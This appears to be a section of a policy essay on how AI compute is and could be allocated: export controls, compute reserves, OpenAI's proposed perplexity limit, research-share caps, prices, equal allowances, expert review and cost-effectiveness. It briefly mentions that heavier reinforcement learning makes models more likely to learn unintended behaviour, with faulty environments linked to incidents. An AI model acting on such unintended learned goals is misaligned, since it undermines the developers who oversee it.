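Solstice is meant to support the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes the mission as a $5 billion effort. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 297 projects in the first year. Twelve of them are larger, second-phase projects that joined in October. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*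 (Graham, 2026) reports that these twelve awards total $159 million, or about $13 million each.

At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends $159 million on compute and infrastructure in a day and a half, and $5 billion in under seven weeks.

### Export controls

Governments can affect far more compute by controlling who can buy chips. The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules repeatedly. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, which calculates as fast as an H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Before that, the most powerful Nvidia chip China could legally buy was the H20, which counts as 0.15 of an H100.

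The Commerce Department's January 2026 rule explicitly addresses allocation. It limits sales of a given chip model to China to half the volume sold to American customers, and exporters have to certify that the sales won't delay American orders. The proposed GAIN AI Act would have gone further by giving American buyers first refusal, but Congress left it out of that winter's defense law.

The US still has far more AI compute than China. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimated in October that it had about nine times as much, and treated a failure of the export controls as a future risk. IAPS put the US share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2025 at 75% and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. The two estimates may count different things, so the higher ratio isn't good evidence that the gap has widened. The controls also aren't the only cause of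 the gap, since American companies invest far more than Chinese ones.

At recent rates of progress, a ninefold shortage of compute amounts to a delay of seven to ten months, close to Z.ai's lag of six or seven months in cybersecurity. So export controls probably delay Chinese capabilities, by months rather than years.

Export controls are a poor tool for steering compute toward chosen problems. A chip kept out of China is unavailable for cancer research there as well as for weapons, and the American company that buys it instead decides how to use it.

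### Quotas and reserves

Sastry and colleagues also consider limiting the total supply of chips. A production quota would be simple, but it would raise prices for everyone and discourage investment in new factories, and it would not determine who gets the chips.

One option is a "compute reserve," in which one or more governments buy chips at market price and release them as safety work catches up. In one example, the authorities review progress every six months. If AI is advancing too fast, they fill only half of each customer's order and keep the rest until at least the next review. Meanwhile, they can rent out the reserved chips for less risky work, so the reserve would steer compute as well as slow its growth.

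The reserve would be extremely expensive. The world spends about $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, so half of six months' orders, including buildings, would cost $250 billion, or fifty times as much as the Genesis Mission. At the current rate of improvement, a chip held for six months would lose about 18% of its value relative to new ones, though rents for existing chips rose during the 2026 shortage. Whoever ran the reserve would also have great power over an entire industry, a concern Sastry and colleagues share.

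A government could get chips sooner by moving ahead of other buyers. Sastry and colleagues note that the Defense Production Act lets the US Department of Defense order standard products and require the seller to fill its order first. When suppliers are sold out years ahead, this priority may be worth more than extra money, but it takes chips from other customers' orders.

### A limit on one kind of training

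In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limiting models instead of chips. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If a model gives each token in a text of T tokens the probability p, its loss and perplexity are

loss = −(1/T) × (sum of ln p over all tokens)

perplexity = e^loss

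Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). That is a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model typically assigns the correct next token a probability of one half. OpenAI measured this loss on code, which is easier to predict than ordinary prose, so it can't be compared with the losses in the Chinchilla formula.

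Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go past a certain perplexity until they can monitor AI behavior well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman endorsed the idea a week later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say what the first limit would be, who would check it or what the penalty would be. This is a company's proposal, but a government could adopt something similar, and it is a good example of how a rule about models redirects compute.

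Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws, replied on December 4. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit, the first being that it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability measure, while GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, first.

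The second drawback is that a developer could make its loss look worse without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the deliberately silly example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model has infinite perplexity because it gives some real text a probability of zero, but it could still be brilliant. Comparisons are difficult even when developers are honest. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 700, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token and the one that uses 1,300 has 0.54. Dividing by characters instead of tokens would fix the tokenization problem.

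Kaplan's last objection matters most for allocation. A developer that reached the limit would still have all its chips and would use more of them for reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this makes models more likely to learn to do things nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

If a limit on pre-training shifted compute toward reinforcement learning, it would probably also change which capabilities arrive first, although nobody proposed the limit for that purpose. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, so the limit would favor mathematics and programming over fields that depend more on broad reading.

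OpenAI's history suggests that a limit based on perplexity would not slow AI very much overall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexity, although almost three years separated them. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the company's progress until late 2025.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates this using 19 open reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open models. So a limit would at most halve the pace of progress, though the estimate ranges from about a third to three-quarters of the old speed. The true effect could be smaller, because developers would put more compute into what remained legal. It could also be larger, since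 Khatri and colleagues found that each base model sets a ceiling on what reinforcement learning can achieve. The best closed models may also behave differently from open ones.

### Limiting the share that goes to research

A rule could also govern how companies divide their compute. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Regulators, or the companies themselves, could then cap the share that goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 64% to 19%, while customers' share rises from 19% to 51% and the share for other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%.

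They roughly estimate that capping research at 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. A simple calculation gives about the same delay. Cutting that share from 64% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.3, and a company that quadruples its compute every year makes that up in about 12 or 13 months.

The hard part is classifying research, because a safety experiment can also make models more capable. Larsen and Dean would count any such experiment as capabilities research, which would close an obvious loophole but also put some useful safety work under the cap.

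A regulator that wants more compute for safety can take it from customers or from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models this choice. Taking compute from capabilities research gives safety work more time but delays the benefits of better models, so when those benefits are large enough, it is better to take it from customers. In the baseline, taking compute from customers early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. Both reductions remove about half of the underlying hazard, so they depend heavily on how productive Gan assumes safety research to be, which nobody has measured.

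### Where a small public share is enough

The public machines in the table hold less than 1% of the world's AI compute, but scientific models are small enough for that share to matter. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (2026) lists an INCITE award to Rama Ranganathan of the University of Chicago for protein design, with 550,000 node-hours on Aurora and 90,000 on Polaris, an older machine. Colossus 2 could do that much calculation in about two hours. But at 40% utilization, the Aurora time alone comes to about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times the compute used to train ESM3, a protein-design model from 2024. At 10%, which is more realistic for a research team on an unfamiliar machine, it would still nearly match the compute used for ESM3.

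A government can give a field like protein design its own specialized model if the data exist, but it can't build a general model for each field, because general models need hundreds of times more compute.

A government could pay companies to use their models on a chosen problem. By Binder's cost estimate, an average second-phase Genesis award would pay for about five efforts the size of OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, though OpenAI used an unreleased model that wasn't for sale. Rules on how companies divide their own compute would affect much more computing capacity. One percent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 H100 equivalents, nearly three times Britain's AI Research Resource.

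## How should a society decide which problems get the most compute?

In September 2025, Sam Altman wrote that ten gigawatts of compute might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or how to tutor every student on earth. If compute is limited, he wrote, people will have to pick one of the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build." Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman* (2025) reprints the passage.

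Ten gigawatts would power enough of Nvidia's GB200 chips to equal about 12 million H100s, or four-fifths of all the AI compute in the world in January 2026. Nobody has shown that either project needs that much, and Altman said "maybe." Researchers could use the chips for something else once they found a cure, but tutoring would need its chips for as long as there are students.

Altman planned a factory that would produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. At that rate, the second project would start ten weeks after the first, and it would hardly matter which came first. But The Independent notes that reaching this rate would probably take years, and OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

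In *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), a clip from the podcast The Knowledge Project, the interviewer asks Brockman whether a huge data center might one day work only on cancer, and why OpenAI puts a user's request for an image ahead of solving cancer. According to Summify's summary of the full interview, *OpenAI Co-Founder on the AI Race, the Sam Altman Firing*, Brockman answered that society must set priorities, and that OpenAI balances its free service against hard problems such as cancer. In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he told Kantrowitz that OpenAI's two top priorities are a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and that it didn't have enough compute for even those two. He said the pain of dividing compute "goes up, not down, over time."

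Cancer research and image generation don't always have to compete for compute. People making images want them right away, but some research could wait and run at night on chips that customers leave idle. That doesn't help with projects big enough to need the chips all day.

Altman and Brockman speak for OpenAI, which sells compute. The AI Corner's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman finally talked. 10 things matter* quotes Altman: "We rent or buy compute, and then we resell it at a margin." They may well be right that compute is scarce, but OpenAI benefits if people conclude that the answer is more data centers.

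### Building until nobody has to choose

Metatrends' *Solving Everything* takes Altman's example as a sign that humanity is in the last era when it must choose between grand challenges. This is roughly right for any fixed task, because the cost of a given capability has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a tutor as good as today's would soon need a small fraction of ten gigawatts.

People don't stick to a fixed set of tasks, though. In OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Sarah Friar writes that when useful intelligence gets cheaper, "more work becomes worth doing." She reports that OpenAI cut the cost of serving its models by 20%, so the same chips can do 25% more work. If demand for tokens grows tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in May 2026, new requests would use up that extra capacity in about five weeks. Friar doesn't promise that the need to choose which problems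 get compute will disappear, and she says OpenAI isn't trying to build the most infrastructure possible.

Greg Brockman doesn't expect the supply of compute to catch up with demand. In Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI’s Plan To Win*, he estimated that 10 to 20 million people were using AI agents, compared with about a billion using ChatGPT. The number of agent users could therefore grow 50- to 100-fold without ChatGPT gaining any new users.

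In one famous case in health care, more supply did end the need to choose between patients. In the early 1960s, a Seattle hospital program had too few dialysis machines, so a committee of local citizens decided which patients with kidney failure would live, considering factors such as income, marriage and churchgoing. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare, the federal insurance program, to nearly everyone with kidney failure, and the committees disappeared. The number of dialysis patients then grew from about 10,000 to more than half a million. By the late 2010s, people with kidney failure were about 1% of Medicare's members but accounted for about 7% of the traditional program's spending. Congress had ended the choice between dialysis patients, but it paid for their treatment from a budget that also had to cover other needs.

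Building more compute is probably worthwhile anyway. It just doesn't tell anyone how to divide what exists during the years of waiting.

### Letting prices decide

Companies could sell compute to whoever pays most. A buyer's offer shows how much they want the compute compared with everything else the money could buy, which no committee knows. High prices also pay for more chips.

AI companies only partly work this way now. Ojha's *The Compute Crunch* describes how companies competing for users avoid raising prices and instead use rate limits, usage caps and "selective generosity for strategic customers". So companies are already deciding who goes without, in ways customers can't easily see.

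Prices are a flawed way to allocate compute because what people offer depends on their wealth as well as their need. Suppose a trading firm would pay $5 million for a month on a cluster of chips. The same month would produce a snakebite treatment worth $50 million to the farmers it would save, but together they could raise only $1 million. The trading firm gets the chips. The Decoder's *Greg Brockman predicts AI will let small teams match the output of large ones* similarly notes that people will have to be able to pay for compute in the compute-driven economy Brockman forecasts. Prices also miss benefits that spread beyond the buyer. Anyone can use OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof for free, so no customer had a reason to pay what it was worth to everybody.

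Economists usually reply that society should keep the auction and have someone with more money bid on the farmers' behalf. In the example, a government or charity could win the chips by bidding a little over $5 million. This is the best defense of allocating compute by price, but it depends on public budgets keeping up with competing bids.

Those budgets may not keep up with the price of compute. In *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, Dwarkesh Patel considers what would happen if Anthropic's revenue kept growing tenfold a year while its compute only tripled. Each unit of compute would have to bring in 3.3 times as much revenue every year. If rents rose at the same rate, a charity with a fixed budget could rent less than a third as many chips each year as the year before. Better methods would let it do more with each chip, but commercial users would have the same methods and far more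 chips.

### An equal share for everyone

Another way to deal with unequal wealth is to give everyone the same amount of compute. In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget," an idea he called strange-sounding. According to TechSpot, he had earlier wondered about "universal basic compute," in which each person would get a share of a future model's compute to use, resell or donate to cancer research.

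Giving everyone an equal share of compute lets people judge for themselves what matters and protects them from being outbid. It would also counter one future Altman describes in the joint interview, in which everyone gets richer but a few people who amass compute become trillionaires.

Dividing the 15 million H100e of January 2026 equally among 8.2 billion people would give each person about 2.6 minutes of one H100 a day, worth 9 cents at $2 an hour, or $32 a year. The daily share would cover many everyday questions. At the price Friar gives for GPT-5.6 Luna, 9 cents buys about 73,000 tokens of output, roughly the length of a short novel. Large problems would require people to pool their shares. An effort like the one on Navier–Stokes, which Binder put at $2.7 million, would need a year's allowance from about 84,000 people. Altman's ten-gigawatt cancer project would need the entire shares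 of four out of every five people on Earth.

Letting people resell their compute allowance would make pooling easier, but many poor people would presumably sell, and the compute would end up with the same buyers as before. A defender can reply that the sellers would at least have the money, and that they know best whether they need cash or tokens. But then the allowance is mostly a cash payment, which weakens the argument for handing out compute in particular.

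The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all* argues that access to intelligence doesn't produce a just outcome by itself, because good ideas still have to get through political and economic institutions. Altman's own alternative is to make AI so cheap that nobody needs an allowance. More recently he has favored "collective ownership," whether of compute, shares or something else. Weeks, who reports this change, argues that real redistribution requires legislation and progressive taxes.

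### Experts and elected governments

Expert reviewers can judge whether a project is likely to work, which neither prices nor equal shares account for. Programs that award time on public supercomputers already rely on such reviewers.

There is decent evidence that reviewers can predict, to some extent, which projects will do well. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and found that projects with better review scores went on to produce more publications, citations and patents. But in 2018, Elizabeth Pier and colleagues had 43 reviewers score 25 NIH applications and found essentially no agreement between reviewers who read the same application. Both results make sense if reviewers can tell good proposals from bad ones but can't rank the good ones. All 25 applications had eventually won funding, so they were probably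 all good. Some funders, including New Zealand's Health Research Council, now choose by lottery among proposals that pass review.

Reviewers have a harder time comparing fields than projects within one. A panel of cancer biologists can pick the best cancer project, but its members have no special authority on whether cancer matters more than schooling. That is a question about values, and voters and the governments they elect are the natural people to answer it.

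Elected governments give well-organized groups more than their share. In 1999, Cary Gross and colleagues compared NIH funding with the years of healthy life Americans lost to each disease. AIDS, breast cancer and diabetes got more money than would be expected from this measure, and chronic lung disease got less.

Companies also lobby. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* notes that OpenAI urged California's governor to veto SB 1047, a 2024 safety bill that also included a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, and he did. In 2026, OpenAI's own policy proposals included broader access to AI. The critique allows for a sympathetic reading, in which OpenAI objected to a state regulating AI but not to a public cluster.

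Many countries avoid some of these problems by having the legislature set the budget for each broad area and experts choose projects within it. This seems sensible for public compute too, though a legislature still represents people abroad poorly, and they make up most of the world's cancer patients and students.

### Counting what the next chip would achieve

A government that wants to do the most good with its compute could estimate the benefit of each option and fund the best. Like a company dividing chips among its products, it should compare how much the next unit of compute would add to each. For a research problem, that depends on how important and solvable the problem is and how much people have already put into it, so ranking problems by importance alone would be a mistake.

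Suppose each doubling of compute spending on a problem adds a fixed amount to the chance of solving it. Then the expected gain from extra spending is

gain = B × p × log₂(1 + x/S)

B is the benefit of a solution, p is the added chance per doubling, S is the spending so far and x is the extra spending. The table uses invented numbers for three medical problems, with x at $100 million:

| Problem | Healthy years gained if solved (B) | Compute spending so far (S) | Added chance per doubling (p) | Expected gain from the next $100 million |
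|---|---|---|---|---|
| A common cancer | 100 million | $10 billion | 5 points | 72,000 years |
| Drug-resistant infections | 20 million | $200 million | 10 points | 1.17 million years |
| Snakebite | 5 million | $10 million | 10 points | 1.73 million years |

In this example, cancer is 20 times as important as snakebite but comes last, because another $100 million raises spending on it by only 1% and barely changes the chance of a solution. The same money takes spending on snakebite from $10 million to $110 million, about three and a half doublings, which adds 35 percentage points to the chance of a solution.

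The ranking changes as soon as someone acts on it. A second $100 million for snakebite would gain only 470,000 years, so the next four payments should go to infections. After that, snakebite is the best choice again. The ranking also depends heavily on past spending. If the world had spent only $100 million on compute for cancer, the next $100 million would gain 5 million years and cancer would come first by a wide margin. Nobody has published how much the world has spent on this, so the table is no evidence against Altman's cancer project.

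When the extra spending is small, the gain per dollar is roughly proportional to B × p/S. Some charitable funders use the same three factors, which they call importance, tractability and neglectedness. Brockman gave a similar reason for putting the GPT models ahead of Sora. He told Kantrowitz that "it's not about relative importance of these things" and that OpenAI could see how to push the GPT line further.

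The formula needs care in two situations. If a project achieves nothing until it has ten gigawatts, as one could read Altman's example, the first nine achieve nothing on their own, and the only useful comparison is between whole projects. And if someone would solve the problem later anyway, B should count only the benefit of having the solution sooner. For example, if a treatment would save a million healthy years of life annually, using ten times as much compute might bring a purely computational result forward by 0.9 years, saving 900,000 healthy years. The gain would be smaller for a new drug, because extra compute doesn't shorten the trials.

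The biggest weakness of this approach is p, which is mostly guesswork and often comes from people who want the money. If the snakebite researchers had exaggerated and the true figure was 2 points per doubling, their gain would drop to about 350,000 years and infections would come first. A funder can protect itself by paying in stages, because a small first award tests the researchers' estimate at little cost, at least where progress shows early. OpenAI did something like this when it tried an easier fluid problem before Navier–Stokes.

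### What health services have learned

Health services have made choices like these for decades. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which treatments the National Health Service should pay for. It measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year in full health, or two years at half of full health. For most of NICE's history, its usual limit for approving a treatment has been a cost of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY.

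In 2015, the economist Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated what the health service gives up when it spends money on a new treatment. They found that each additional £13,000 or so of spending produced about one QALY. If they are right, a drug that costs £26,000 per QALY gives its patients one healthy year for every two that other patients lose. The loss is easy to overlook because the patients who bear it are harder to identify than the ones who receive the drug. A government that builds a cancer data center would face the same problem, since nobody would know which other projects had lost their chips.

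Setting priorities by calculation alone can produce results people won't accept. In 1990, Oregon ranked hundreds of treatments for its Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes, largely by cost-effectiveness. Capping a tooth ranked just above surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can be fatal. The arithmetic made some sense, because the state could cap about a hundred teeth for the price of one operation. Officials discarded the list and reordered the treatments partly by hand.

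Some of Oregon's data were poor, but the disagreement was also about values. People differ on how many small benefits add up to one life and how much extra weight to give the worst off. Altman's choice raises the same questions, because it is between a modest benefit for a billion or more students and a very large benefit for fewer people. QALYs can't settle it because they don't measure education.

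The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin started from this disagreement in 1997. They argued that people who can't agree on principles may still accept a decision if the procedure is fair, and they proposed four conditions for one. They had private American health insurers in mind, so their conditions carry over to AI companies better than one might expect:

| Condition | For a health insurer | For an AI company or public program |
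|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Publish decisions and the reasons for them | Publish how much compute goes to each broad subject, and why |
| Relevance | Give reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on patients' needs within a budget | Explain why a problem deserves chips ahead of others |
| Appeals | Let patients challenge a refusal and present new evidence | Let researchers reapply when the evidence changes |
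| Enforcement | Have someone make sure the insurer does all this | Have an outside auditor check the figures and the process |

No leading AI company currently publishes how it divides its research compute by subject. Companies would object that such figures help competitors. Publishing broad categories after a six-month delay would address much of that objection, because research plans go out of date quickly.

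Critics of Daniels and Sabin often point out, rightly, that a fair procedure can still reach a bad decision and that someone has to decide who counts as fair-minded. But an appeals process with public reasons gives people a way to find and correct mistakes. It can also use expected benefit as a starting point, which is roughly NICE's approach. NICE publishes a cost per QALY, takes comments, hears appeals and sometimes makes exceptions.

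The comparison with health care has limits. NICE usually has trial results that show what a treatment does, whereas a research funder has to guess what a project will produce. NICE also advises a single health service with a fixed budget, but no single body controls the world's compute. Daniels and Sabin's conditions are therefore most practical for public machines and for whatever compute a company sets aside for public benefit.

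### Which capability should come first

So far, the order in which solutions arrive has mattered only because people wait longer for some of them. The order can matter much more for dangerous capabilities. A tool that finds security flaws does a lot of good if defenders get it a year before attackers, but a lot of harm if attackers get it first. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the principle of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones.

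*Greg Brockman*, a collection of Brockman's statements, quotes him on a "defenders window" in cybersecurity, a period when the strongest AI tools can help defenders and haven't yet spread widely. OpenAI has also let partners assess an advanced cybersecurity tool before its wider release, according to Sherwood News' *Altman*.

A head start is enough only if it lasts longer than it takes to put the defense in place. Open-weight models trail by six or seven months in cybersecurity, which is plenty of time to fix a cloud service, since its owner can update it overnight. It may not be enough for hospital equipment or power stations, whose owners rarely update software. The problem is worse in biology, where even the COVID-19 vaccines took more than seven months to test and distribute.

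Giving defenders more compute is a good way to get a defense in place before the dangerous capability arrives, provided they can install the fix quickly. If the defense needs trials, factories or new equipment, more compute speeds up only the design, and getting the defense in place first may also require slowing the dangerous capability.

Some uses of compute might be worth slowing because a catastrophe, unlike a delay, is permanent. But a delay also harms the people who would have benefited sooner. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of biological AI would save 20,000 lives a year but could also help someone cause a pandemic that kills 10 million. A year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of that pandemic by half a percentage point, which would save 50,000 lives on average, but not if it lowered the chance by a tenth of a point, which would save 10,000. Nobody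 can measure the chance that precisely, so people with the same values can reasonably disagree about whether to delay.

It is also hard to slow progress selectively. Finding a flaw takes a model the same skill whether an engineer will fix it or a thief will exploit it. And a country or company that holds back may let a less careful one develop a capability first. In October 2014, the US government paused federal funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause didn't cover privately funded work or laboratories abroad, and the government lifted it in December 2017 after setting up a review process.

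These objections are stronger against slowing a whole field than against narrow restrictions. A developer can train a biology model and give only vetted researchers access to its riskiest abilities, and companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests. Measures like these keep most of the medical benefit. They work as long as nobody releases an equally capable model without them, which could be a matter of months, judging by the recent record in cybersecurity.
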